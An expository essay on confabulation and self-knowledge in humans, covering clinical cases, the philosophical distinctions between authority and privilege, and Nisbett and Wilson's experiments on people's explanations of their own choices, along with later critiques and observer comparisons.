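# Confabulation and Self-Knowledge: What False Explanations Show About Access to Our Own Attitudes and Reasons

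## What is confabulation, and which kinds of self-knowledge could it threaten?

Confabulation is giving a sincere but ill-grounded account of oneself without realising that it is made up. Neurologists first used the word for patients with failing memories. Psychologists and philosophers now also apply it to healthy people, mostly when their explanations of why they chose, believed or did something have little to do with what actually moved them. We ordinarily take people's word about their own minds, so experiments that elicit such explanations have become central evidence in the debate over self-knowledge, which here means knowledge of one's own mental states.

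Suppose a woman has job offers from a hospital and an insurance company, and takes the hospital's. When a friend asks why, she says that the work is more useful and the training better. But she visited the hospital on a sunny morning and the insurer in heavy rain, and if the weather had been reversed, she would have chosen the insurer. Her answer leaves out something that made the difference. She may still have weighed the usefulness of the work, and nothing in the story gives reason to doubt that she knows she prefers the hospital job. Her preference, its causes, and her reasons for it are different things, and she could be wrong about one without being wrong about the others.

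Her preference is a propositional attitude, which is a mental state directed at a proposition. Here the proposition is that she works at the hospital, and she wants it to be true. Believing that it will rain and intending to catch the early train are also propositional attitudes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes the considerations that favour an action from a person's motivating reasons, which are the considerations the person acts on, and illustrates the difference with Othello. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. She has not, so her infidelity cannot favour any action, but it is still the consideration he acts on. His jealousy is not a motivating reason in this sense, because he is thinking about her conduct and not his own emotion. A false consideration can therefore be someone's real reason. Someone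 can also see a good reason for an action and do it for a different one, so the merits of the hospital job do not establish why the woman took it.

The sunshine is a mere cause because it influenced her but was not something she weighed. The word "mere" is needed because many philosophers hold that motivating reasons are causes too. People seldom offer mere causes when asked to explain themselves, and listeners seldom welcome such answers. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, imagines someone who prefers a branded yogurt and explains that the advertising made it look like something sophisticated people eat. Even if that is true, we expect the person to talk about the flavour.

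### From the memory clinic to the hiring committee

In the late nineteenth century, the Russian physician Sergei Korsakoff noticed that many alcoholic patients with amnesia described in detail events that had never happened. A few years later, the German-speaking neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke called such accounts *Konfabulationen*. Hirstein (2009), in *Introduction*, gives a typical case: a man who retired twenty years ago says that he spent yesterday at the office doing the year-end inventory. Like other such patients, he seems to believe what he says and is not trying to deceive anyone.

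Over the twentieth century, the word "confabulation" came to be used for more than memory. Hirstein attributes this partly to two 1965 articles by the neurologist Norman Geschwind, who applied the word to a patient who reported seeing things in an empty part of the visual field and to another who misnamed objects held in the hand. Clinicians came to use it for paralysed patients who deny their paralysis and blame arthritis for an arm that will not move. Eventually researchers extended it to healthy people. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes a company director who hires Tim over Arya and explains that Tim was more confident and had more relevant experience. In fact, Arya performed just as well and had just as much experience. The director chose Tim because of a bias, but is unaware of it and instead gives reasons of the kind that usually justify a hiring decision.

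Bortolotti stresses the likeness between the director and the retired office worker. Both lack access to the information that would support a correct answer, and both sincerely give a plausible answer instead. Clinicians have long distinguished provoked confabulation, which comes in reply to a question, from spontaneous confabulation, which comes unprompted. Schnider (2003) describes a 58-year-old woman in hospital who was convinced that she was at home and had to feed her baby, who was in fact over thirty. A tax accountant walked out of the hospital believing that a taxi was waiting to take him to a meeting. Schnider's group compared patients with similarly severe memory failure and found that each form could occur without the other. Healthy people also produce provoked confabulations when pressed for details they do not remember, but the confusion about present reality that marks the spontaneous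 form appears only after brain damage.

Studies of healthy people's explanations therefore concern the provoked form. A healthy person who explains a choice is answering a question, and she is not confused about where she is or what year it is. Theories of what has gone wrong in the brain of the woman with the grown-up baby may not apply to such explanations.

### What makes an account a confabulation

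Hirstein defines confabulation by the grounds for a claim. A person confabulates if she makes a claim, believes it and is confident of it, while the thought behind it is ill-grounded, she does not know that it is ill-grounded, and she ought to know. She "ought" to know in the sense that she would have rejected the thought if her brain's checking processes had been working properly. The traditional definition, a false report about a memory, is too narrow even for clinical cases. A patient who has given the wrong weekday four times running and now says "Tuesday" on a Tuesday is right by luck, and Hirstein would still count the answer as a confabulation. On his theory, clinical confabulation requires two failures, one in a system that supplies knowledge (of the past, say, or of one's own body) and one in the processes that check what the system supplies. A patient with only the first kind of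 damage admits the problem and looks for help.

The requirement that she ought to know fits healthy people poorly. The job-taker's brain is working normally, and she could not discover the weather's influence by attending to her own thoughts. Somebody would have to compare many applicants on wet and dry days. Bortolotti therefore requires only that the person is ignorant of key causes of her attitude or choice and makes an ill-grounded claim about those causes. The person often forms further unsupported beliefs as well, as the director does in believing that Arya lacked confidence, but the definition does not require this. No definition is generally accepted, and Bortolotti and Cox argue in *Faultless ignorance* (2009) that the existing definitions of this kind do not give sufficient conditions.

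What the two definitions share is enough for the experiments, but they differ in what a confabulation can be about. Under Bortolotti's definition, a confabulation is always a mistake about causes, while Hirstein's allows any kind of claim, including "I prefer the hospital job". Only evidence can settle whether healthy people confabulate about their attitudes, and not only about where those attitudes came from.

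Unlike liars, people who confabulate don't know that their explanations are false. Some evidence suggests that ordinary confabulators aren't trying to impress anyone either. Keeling points to experiments from 1989 in which Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked people to write down the reasons for their attitudes. People made up reasons even though they had been told that nobody would ever read them.

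Ordinary error also differs from confabulation. Suppose the woman took the hospital job because she thought it paid more, but it actually pays less. When she says she took it "because it pays more," she correctly reports her reason, even though she is mistaken about the salary.

Confabulation is harder to distinguish from self-deception. Self-deceived people believe something despite good evidence against it, typically because they want it to be true. An example is a doctor who dismisses in himself the symptoms he would diagnose as cancer in a patient. The definitions of confabulation do not require such a motive, and the job-taker may simply have given the explanation that seemed most likely. Keeling, however, thinks that people who confabulate usually do have a motive. On this view, they want to have met an obligation to explain their attitudes by reasons, and this wish leads them to overrate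 signs that they had a reason and to overlook signs that they had none, such as being unable to remember weighing it. If Keeling is right, much everyday confabulation is a mild form of self-deception.

### Authority and privilege

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) distinguishes two claims that philosophers have traditionally made for self-knowledge. The first, authority, is that it is more secure than other knowledge, and in particular that people are more reliable about their own minds than about anyone else's. The second, privilege, is that people reach it by a route nobody else can take. Terms vary among writers, sometimes confusingly. Byrne, in *Introspection and Evidence*, calls the greater reliability "privileged access" and the exclusive route "peculiar access". Byrne's example is an itch. I learn of your itch from your scratching, the insect bite on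 your arm, or what you tell me, but I need none of these to learn of mine.

Privilege (a way of knowing one's own mind that no one else has) and authority (greater reliability about it) do not guarantee each other, though it is natural to suppose that the first explains the second. Byrne imagines a clairvoyant into whose head the winners of horse races simply pop. This person sometimes knows the winner in a way the rest of us cannot, yet may be wrong most of the time. An inner faculty could likewise be available to only one person and still be unreliable.

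Authority without privilege is also possible, because we could be the best judges of our own minds while using the same methods we use on everyone else. A woman who has lived with her brother for forty years predicts his moods better than a stranger does, though both go by what he says and does. We have each spent more time with ourselves than with anyone else, and a review of Peter Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that the background knowledge needed to interpret a person may be much easier to come by in one's own case. Infallibility is the one kind of authority that interpretation could not give us, because interpretation draws on background assumptions, some of which will be false. Few philosophers now defend infallibility about attitudes.

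Philosophers disagree about how large an advantage counts as authority. In an exchange with the philosopher Jordi Fernández, Carruthers asks in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* whether anyone would speak of authority if people were right about themselves 25 per cent of the time and about others 20 per cent. He denies authority only in a stronger sense, on which other people cannot normally correct what we say about our own thoughts. He regards it as an open empirical question whether we have authority in the weaker sense of being right more often about ourselves than about others. The weaker claim is easier to test, but a result consistent with it may still be evidence against the stronger one.

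### Introspection and self-interpretation

The claim that we have privileged access to our own minds is a claim about the method by which we know them. Andreotta's *Confabulation and Introspection* uses the example of intending to watch *Back to the Future*. If I have that intention, I seem to know it immediately, but to find out whether my friend has it, I must ask or watch what my friend does. Introspection is whatever method gives me this knowledge in my own case, provided that it does not work by inference from my behaviour, my circumstances or general theories about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection adds that a process does not qualify if it yields knowledge of other minds in a similar way.

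People can interpret themselves in the same way they interpret others. The philosopher Krista Lawlor describes a woman, Katherine, who lingers over the memory of holding a newborn as she puts away clothes her son has outgrown. When an acquaintance announces a pregnancy, Katherine feels something that could be envy, and beside her son's crib the words "have another" run through her mind. These experiences could reflect a wish for a second child or just a daydream. Katherine imagines a baby in her arms, notices that the thought makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child. A close friend who knew all this could draw the same conclusion in the same way.

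The friend could not know all of it unless Katherine told her, as Byrne emphasizes. Katherine's evidence consists of memories, feelings and inner speech, which she must already know about somehow. An account of self-knowledge as interpretation must therefore still explain how we get the evidence. Carruthers holds that we know our attitudes only by interpreting such evidence, but he accepts that we have direct access to our own sensations and images. The disagreement is over whether we also have direct access to our beliefs, intentions and decisions.

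Either method could have produced the job-taker's answer. She might have remembered weighing the training, or she might have asked herself, without noticing, why a person like her would choose a hospital. She would give the same answer either way, and giving it might feel the same.

### What a study would have to show

Ignorance of causes is the easiest to demonstrate. An experimenter varies some factor, shows that people's choices shift with it, and asks them why they chose as they did. If they leave the factor out, or deny it when asked, they do not know that it influenced them. The standard example is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's experiment with identical stockings, where position influenced people's choices but did not figure in their explanations. Ignorance alone does not show that people lack authority, because outsiders may know even less. To show that, a study needs an observer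 test, which compares people's reports about themselves with the guesses of outsiders who have similar public information. If the outsiders do as well and make the same mistakes, there is also some reason to think that both groups use the same method, which is some evidence against privilege.

To count against knowledge of motivating reasons, a study has to give grounds for thinking that the consideration a person cites played no part in her choice, for instance because it first occurred to her when somebody asked. Finding a cause she failed to mention is not enough. The sun may have made the hospital look cheerful, and the woman may have counted a cheerful workplace in its favour. The weather was then a cause of her choice, but the cheerfulness was her reason, and she is right about her reason if she cites it. A false consideration can still be a person's reason, as Othello's was, so showing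 that what she cites is false is not enough either. The study also has to rule out that she took "why?" as an invitation to defend her choice rather than a request to report her reasons.

Mistakes about attitudes are harder to demonstrate, because the experimenter needs a measure of what the person believes or wants at the moment of the report, and that measure cannot depend on the report itself. An earlier statement is not enough, because reflecting on a question can change a person's mind. If a woman talks herself into preferring the insurer and then says she prefers it, she is not mistaken about her attitude.

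Even a clear case of error would not show that we lack privileged access to our own minds. Georges Rey, replying to Carruthers, compares such errors to the way people attending to one thing miss another in plain view, which nobody takes as proof that they are blind. Rey would want to see failure across the board, with inattention controlled for. Carruthers relies instead on the pattern of the errors, and holds that our mistakes about ourselves parallel our mistakes about other people. This claim can be tested, and it could fail. Fernández argues that if people misreport their own beliefs because doing so makes them feel better, they have no reason to make the same mistake about a stranger, so the mistake is no evidence that they judge themselves and the stranger by the same method.

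## What did Nisbett and Wilson find?

In the 1960s and 1970s, several cognitive psychologists suggested that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not of the thinking itself. George Miller gave the example of being asked for your mother's maiden name. The name comes at once, but you can say little about how you came up with it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, were sympathetic but complained that nobody had offered evidence for this outside perception and memory. People also readily explain why they took a job or dislike a colleague. If they cannot observe the process behind a choice, their explanations must come from something else.

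Nisbett and Wilson, psychologists then at the University of Michigan, drew three conclusions. First, people often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus (a word, a noise, an object's place in a row) affected a judgment or choice. Sometimes they do not know that the stimulus was there, that they responded to it, or that any mental process took place. Second, when people do report such an effect, they may be applying theories they already held about what causes what, rather than remembering what went on in their minds. Third, when their reports are correct, it is because the theory happened to fit the case, not because they observed the process.

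Evidence of error directly supports only the claim about inaccuracy. A person could misremember what went on in her mind without relying on any theory, and her correct reports could come from memory.

### Two cords and a seizure

Some of the evidence came from older experiments. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory strewn with poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People soon thought of lengthening one with an extension cord, but after each solution Maier told them to find a different one. Most never thought on their own of tying a weight to one cord, swinging it, and catching it while holding the other. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier wandered around the room and casually set one of the cords in motion. People then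 usually found the solution within 45 seconds.

Maier immediately asked people how they had got the idea. Some said that it had just dawned on them. A psychology professor described thinking of swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees. When Maier pressed them, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. These people may have noticed its influence, or they may simply have judged it a plausible cause once they were looking for one. Before he set the cord swinging, Maier showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, which he had already established was useless as a hint. Everyone in this group said that the twirling weight had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

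The people who saw the decoy left out the real cause and put another in its place. Their answer could be partly right, because Maier had shown only that the twirling weight did not help by itself, and it may have helped people use the swinging cord. But they would still be wrong to deny that the swinging cord mattered. Nisbett and Wilson themselves raise a more general worry, which is that Maier used only one problem, a spatial one, and people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words.

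Bibb Latané and John Darley's experiments on helping, published together in 1970, do not have that weakness. The more people who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room, the less likely each was to go and help. Latané and Darley asked participants "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the participants kept saying no. But few people would like to admit that they failed to help a stranger having a seizure because others were around, so the denials could have come from shame as well as ignorance.

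Nisbett and Wilson therefore ran a series of small studies of their own, mostly on judgments in which people had little at stake. They made sure that participants knew about both the stimulus and their own response to it, so that they could miss only the connection between the two.

### Why people said "Tide"

In one of these studies, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers in a later task. For example, a student who had learned "ocean–moon" should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight of these pairs made the target answer more common, on average doubling its frequency from 10 to 20 per cent. The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned one in their explanations. They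 said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that they liked the box, or that their mothers used it.

Suppose that 100 students learn "ocean–moon" and 20 of them say "Tide". About ten of the 100 would have said it without the pair. So the pair made the difference for about ten of the 20, and if all 20 deny that it influenced them, about ten of them are wrong. But the experimenter cannot identify any of those ten from the data. A student who answers "My mother uses Tide" may be one of the others, and he may be right. The same holds for the bystanders, some of whom would have stayed in their seats even if they had been alone.

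Even the students whom the word pair did influence may have been partly right. Perhaps "ocean–moon" brought Tide to mind only in students who had grown up with a box of it in the house. Both the word pair and the mother's shopping would then have been necessary, and a student who mentioned only his mother would have named one real cause and missed another. In the studies where a stimulus had an effect, it raised the frequency of the response to between two and four times the control value, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that such stimuli may often have been necessary for the response without being sufficient. Participants may often have been correct in saying that something else mattered more.

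When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. To find out whether these students were really aware of the influence, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word. They divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of the number the pair had actually influenced. For this estimate, they took the number of target answers from students who had learned the pair and subtracted the number from students who had not. In the example above, if five students report an influence, the ratio is five divided by ten, or 50 per cent.

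The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. For some words, the pair had influenced several people but nobody reported it. For at least one word, more than twice as many people reported an influence as had probably been influenced. If people had been aware of the influence, their reports should have matched it more closely. The ratio is a crude measure, though. Even if all 81 students had learned the pair for a given word, a rise from 10 to 20 per cent would amount to only eight people, so a few chance answers could change the ratio a lot. And a ratio of 100 per cent would not have proved awareness, because the ten students who reported an influence could have been the ten who would have said "Tide" anyway.

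### Stockings and nightgowns

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known result by accident, while trying without success to influence people's judgments of clothes by changing how the clothes smelled. Posing as consumer researchers in shops, they asked 378 passers-by which of four nightgowns was of the best quality, and asked 52 others the same about four identical pairs of nylon stockings. In both studies people favoured the right-hand end of the row, and they preferred the rightmost stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. The interviewers then asked directly whether position could have had an effect, and virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

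Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the full distribution of stocking choices, taken from a paper that Wilson and Nisbett published in 1978. From left to right, the shares were 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent. With 52 people, that is 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices, compared with 13 for each pair if the choices had been evenly spread. A result this uneven would occur by chance less than two times in a hundred. The position effect seems real, but it could have produced this distribution by changing only about 11 of the 52 choices.

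Later studies have not always found a preference for the right-hand end. Christenfeld (1995), in *Choices from Identical Options*, reported that people mostly avoid the ends of a row. When a supermarket stocked a product in four rows, 71 per cent of purchases came from the middle two. Dayan (2011), in *Nudge to nobesity II*, reviewed the research on choices from displays and found a general preference for the middle, with only three exceptions, including the stocking study. But in Dayan's own experiments with restaurant menus, dishes were most popular at the top or bottom of a list.

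Attempts to repeat the stocking result have had mixed success. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found the preference for the rightmost item in only one spatial arrangement. A 2005 study with athletic socks, which Nakajima and colleagues describe, found it only when passers-by were short of time. Nakajima and colleagues did find a preference for the right-hand side in their own field studies in Japan. Customers at a university cafeteria emptied the right-hand chopstick bin about twice as fast as the left-hand one, and supermarket shoppers took 181 items from the rightmost of four rows and 127 from the leftmost.

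These field studies repeat only half of the original experiment, because nobody asked the cafeteria customers to explain their choices. The task was also different, since a person reaching for chopsticks knows that one pair is as good as another, while the people looking at the stockings did not know they were identical and thought they were judging quality.

Nakajima and colleagues suspect that the hand people use explains much of the effect. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima's group put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, supposedly for monitoring, which led participants to pick items from a shelf with the other hand. Those using the right hand took 62 per cent of their items from the rightmost row, and those using the left hand took 63 per cent from the leftmost.

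Nisbett and Wilson guessed instead that shoppers like to look around before choosing, so they may have held off on the stockings they saw first, at the left, in favour of those they saw later. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, base an objection on this possibility. If people examined the stockings one after another from left to right, the sequence of comparisons may have influenced them, and position mattered only because it fixed that sequence. A woman who denied that position had affected her would then have given a fair answer to a question about the wrong factor. She might also have denied that the order mattered, but the 1977 paper reports no question about that. Nisbett and Wilson also mention that some people may have suspected the influence and denied it to avoid looking foolish, which would fit the worried glances.

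Still, something about the layout of the row influenced some of these choices, and there is no sign that the shoppers knew it. It is a separate question whether they also misstated their reasons or only left out a cause. It would be odd to expect shoppers to recognize position effects when psychologists who study them find them hard to predict. Bar-Hillel (2015), in *Position effects in choice from simultaneous displays*, calls the subject a conundrum for this reason.

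### The teacher with the accent

Embarrassment is a less likely explanation in Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) study, *The Halo Effect*. They filmed two interviews with the same man, a Belgian who taught psychology and spoke English with a marked accent. In one he was warm, and said he encouraged discussion because he found it stimulating. In the other he was cold, allowed little discussion, and gave weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students watched one interview, rated how much they would like the teacher, and then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

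The warm teacher scored 5.48 for likability on an eight-point scale and the cold one 3.18. Most of those who saw the warm teacher found his appearance appealing, while most of those who saw the cold teacher found the same appearance irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms and accent also differed sharply. The experimenters asked 34 students whether their liking for him had influenced these ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had influenced how much they liked him. The students who had seen the cold teacher said, on balance, that each of the three had made them like him less, which seems to reverse cause and effect.

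The teacher might have smiled more when he was being warm. To rule this out, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions. Without sound, they could not check whether he also softened his accent. They also note that if his looks and accent were unattractive in themselves, they may really have lowered the second group's liking for him, and those students would have been partly right. But then the students who saw the warm teacher were wrong, because on balance they reported that these features had made no difference to them.

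### Causes that had no effect

People also reported influences that the experimenters could not detect. In one study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Nisbett and Wilson prepared four versions, which included a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib, a physical description of the baby, both or neither. Neither passage detectably changed the emotional impact readers reported, with averages less than a tenth of a point apart on a seven-point scale. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. Two thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said it had affected them, mostly by making the scene stronger.

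In another study, 90 students watched a short documentary about poor Jewish people in large cities. Some heard a power saw running in the corridor, and others saw the film out of focus. Neither disturbance had a detectable effect on how they rated the film, and the disturbed groups' ratings were, if anything, very slightly higher. But 55 per cent of those who heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27 per cent of those who saw the film out of focus said the same of the poor focus, and this was the one case in which Nisbett and Wilson found people reasonably accurate.

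An unchanged average does not prove that the saw affected nobody. It could have lowered some people's ratings and raised others', perhaps by making them concentrate. But for the 55 per cent to be right, the increases among the rest would have had to cancel out all of the losses, which seems unlikely. The Updike result has a different weakness, since a scene that ends with a drowned baby may leave little room on a seven-point scale for a messy crib to add anything. In both studies, as Nisbett and Wilson admit, people may also have told the experimenter what they thought he expected to hear. In the film study, he had apologised for the poor viewing conditions just before asking whether they had mattered.

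Nisbett and Wilson conclude that participants across all their studies were "virtually never accurate". This is weak evidence of how often people are wrong in daily life, because the two psychologists deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to go wrong. But most of the stimuli they expected to have an effect had none, and many they expected to have no effect had one. They predicted the influences no better than the participants reported them. Because they had thought about the matter for months and still made the same kind of error, it is hard to attribute the participants' errors to carelessness.

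The studies also do not show that accurate reports are impossible. Nisbett and Wilson write that showing this would require interrupting people in the middle of a judgment, warning them beforehand to watch what their minds were doing, or coaching them in introspection. They questioned their own participants seconds or minutes after the response. The results count against the ordinary practice of asking people for their reasons after the event and taking the answers as a record of what influenced them.

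### Where the answers come from

The wrong answers in these experiments are mostly sensible. Noise does spoil films, and a fine knit is a good quality in a stocking. Nisbett and Wilson propose that when someone asks how a stimulus affected us, we judge how plausible it is that a stimulus of that kind would have that effect, and report our judgment. Some of these judgments come from explicit rules, as when a driver says that she stopped because the light was changing. Others rest on unspoken assumptions that we share with people around us, or on patterns we have noticed, such as always being grumpy after a bad round of golf. If we have no such rule, assumption or pattern to draw on, we look for a resemblance between the stimulus and the response. A twirling weight resembles a pendulum, so people say that the weight gave them the idea of using a pendulum.

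Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, thought of the obvious answer, and quickly checked that his worst enemies had not been there. The check draws on private information, but a stranger could have done the rest. The man would not notice this, because judging what is plausible may feel just like looking into his own mind.

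On this account people will often be right. If a stranger walks up to you, hits you and walks away, you will dislike him and correctly say why. Reports should be true when the real cause is plausible and easy to call to mind, and when there are few other plausible causes that had no effect. They should also be true where people have learned explicit rules for judging. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say with at least some accuracy how much weight they give to different test scores or financial indicators. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to training, and such experts could probably have stated the weights before seeing any cases.

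Reports should be false when the real cause is something nobody would think of as a reason, such as an item's place in a row or a contrast with whatever came just before it. They should also be false when the cause is something that didn't happen. For example, a man's failure to do anything friendly may give us the sense that he dislikes us, and we may then explain that impression by some remark of his that had nothing to do with it. Reports should become less accurate over time, since people forget what was there and fall back on stock explanations.

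The theory would be circular if "implausible" just meant "the kind of cause that people overlook", because it would then fit any result. Plausibility needs an independent measure, and the obvious one is what outsiders expect. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows used this measure in an experiment on judgments of a job applicant. Without such a measure, some of the results are puzzling. For example, a blurred picture seems about as plausible a reason for disliking a film as a noisy corridor, yet twice as many people blamed the noise.

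The position effect raises a further difficulty. According to Kuehberger and colleagues, outsiders can correctly predict the preference for the rightmost item if they have adequate material for imagining the situation. They could not do this if they relied only on a shared theory that position is irrelevant. Kuehberger and colleagues think that we predict other people's choices by simulation, imagining ourselves in their place and seeing what we would choose. Someone who predicts a choice correctly may still explain it wrongly, for example by imagining that she would reach for the last pair but saying that she liked the knit. Still, the finding suggests that people have more to go on than general beliefs about causes.

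### Content and process

Nisbett and Wilson distinguish the contents of the mind from the processes that produce them. They accept that each of us has private knowledge of our personal history, what we are attending to and what sensations we are having, and that we know more than any observer about our emotions, evaluations and plans. They doubt only that we can observe how a stimulus leads to a response. On this view, the woman who took the hospital job would know that she preferred it and might well remember thinking about the training, but she could not observe that thought, or the sunshine, producing her preference.

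Nisbett and Wilson suggest that we mistake the intermediate results of our thinking for the process itself because we can report those results. An acquaintance of theirs insisted that he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But that doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname. The psychology professor in Maier's laboratory probably did picture monkeys, and the picture may even have helped, but it was not the process that solved the problem.

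Knowing the contents of your mind can sometimes help you explain what you did better than an observer could. You may know that you have always hated being slapped on the back, that you were not listening to the music, or that you were pursuing a particular aim. Nisbett and Wilson grant this, but warn that a thought can be vivid and still have had no influence. They treat this as a minor concession, but it may be a larger one, because someone who knows what she was thinking about and what she intended already knows a good part of what we want to know when we ask for her reasons.

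Nisbett and Wilson also apply the distinction between content and process inconsistently. An evaluation is a content, yet they argue from experiments on attitude change that people sometimes cannot report their own evaluations. It is also unclear what counts as a process. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head can list the steps. If the steps are only intermediate results, and the process is whatever leads from one to the next, then nobody could ever report a process and no experiment was needed to show it. If the steps are the process, people can sometimes report one quite well.

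The psychologist Peter White made a related complaint ten years after the paper appeared. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) recount in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that White thought nobody had yet found a valid distinction between process and content, and that the original proposal was untestable for the time being. He thought it had been reduced to a simpler hypothesis, that knowing what went on in one's mind between the stimulus and the response does not make one's account of the causes significantly more accurate. An observer test can check this, but White judged the results available by then inconclusive.

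## Do people explain their choices better than outside observers can?

A correct explanation does not by itself show that someone used introspection. A driver may correctly say that she braked because the light turned red, but her passenger could give the same explanation without any access to her mind. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that people count as aware of an influence on their response only if they report it more accurately than observers who have just a general description of the stimulus and the response. They expected people to fail this test even when their explanations were correct.

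Nisbett and Wilson already had some evidence that observers explain behavior much as participants do. When Latané and Darley described their helping experiments to outsiders, the outsiders said that the presence of other people would make no difference, just as the bystanders had. In the word-pair study, observers' guesses about which pairs would influence which answers correlated positively with the students' own reports, although neither matched the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson borrowed the psychologist Daryl Bem's argument that if participants' reports do not differ from observers', we need not suppose that participants draw on "a fount of privileged knowledge".

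When participants and observers give the same wrong explanation, that is stronger evidence of a shared source than when they give the same correct one. If I look out of the window and you read the forecast, we may both conclude that it is raining because it is. If we both conclude that it is raining when it is dry, we probably got the mistake from the same place. However, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the comparison with observers is confounded, because participants may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, and observers who read a description of the experiment can guess that answer too. This may also lead both groups to the same mistake.

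### The job applicant

Nisbett and Bellows designed an experiment in which they expected people to be accurate about one judgment and inaccurate about others. Women read a long portfolio about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. Some versions mentioned that she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and others left these facts out. Some of the women expected to meet the applicant, and others expected to meet someone else.

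Each woman rated how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed. She then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw a portfolio, answered general questions, such as how much a person's attractiveness would influence how much they liked that person. Nisbett and Bellows measured a fact's actual effect by taking the average rating from women exposed to it and subtracting the average from women who were not.

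The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Judgment | Participants' reports and observers' predictions | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Nisbett and Wilson had predicted this pattern. Our culture has clear ideas about what indicates intelligence, so anyone who applies them should do well on that judgment. The observers' predictions about intelligence correlated .98 with the actual effects, slightly better than the participants' own reports. For the other judgments, Nisbett and Bellows deliberately included influences that people find implausible, such as rating someone more favourably because they are about to meet her. The observers did about as badly as the participants on those judgments.

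The low correlations are uncertain because each compares only five pairs of numbers, one for each fact. With five pairs, a correlation has to reach about .88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so participants with moderate accuracy could easily have produced figures like .14 and .11. The close agreement between participants and observers is harder to attribute to chance because it appeared in all four judgments.

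### What averages can hide

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller argued that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no result could refute, and had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also argued that Nisbett and Bellows had used the wrong statistics by comparing group averages, when the question was whether each person knew what had influenced her.

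Suppose three people are choosing homes and care only about size and location. Ann gives size a weight of 0.9 and location 0.1, Ben does the reverse, and Cara gives each 0.5. All three report their weights correctly. An observer who knows nothing about them guesses 0.5 and 0.5 for everyone. The average weight on size is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5, so the observer's guess matches the group average just as well as the average of the self-reports does, even though it is badly wrong about Ann and Ben.

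Smith and Miller reanalysed the data from the job-applicant experiment person by person. As MacCoun (1983) explains in *In Search of Introspection*, they found that the women who said a fact had influenced them tended to be the ones who gave above-average ratings. The correlations were small but statistically significant, and Smith and Miller took them as clear evidence of access to mental processes. But the women may have inferred the influence from their own ratings, which the observers did not know. A woman who remembered rating the applicant as very likable could have concluded that the good academic record must have helped.

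Averaging cannot explain away the inaccurate reports either. If every woman had been right about what influenced her, the average report would have matched the average effect. So unless the mismatch on liking was due to chance, at least some of the women were wrong.

Critics also objected that each woman read only one portfolio and never saw how her rating would have changed without the coffee spill. Nisbett and the psychologist Lee Ross answered that the same is true of ordinary life, where we never meet two teachers who differ only in warmth.

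Other psychologists responded by having each participant judge many cases, so that the researchers could estimate what influenced that individual. MacCoun's review of these studies describes conflicting results. Wright and Rip asked high-school students and their parents to rank 32 imaginary colleges, then estimate what had mattered in their own rankings and in each other's. People were more accurate about themselves than their relatives were about them, even though the relatives knew them well and had just done the same task.

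Weiss and Brown found that women explained their own moods no better than outsiders did. The women recorded their moods every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, their views about what had affected their moods differed widely from what the daily records indicated, and outsiders gave almost the same answers as the women. Wilson and two colleagues later found similar results.

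Peter White reported in 1980 that people explained their judgments more accurately straight away than a week later, which would suggest that they remembered something about how they had made those judgments. But when Sprangers, van den Brink and colleagues reanalysed White's data in *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987), they found no evidence that memory had helped. Their own experiment with 51 undergraduates did not support White either.

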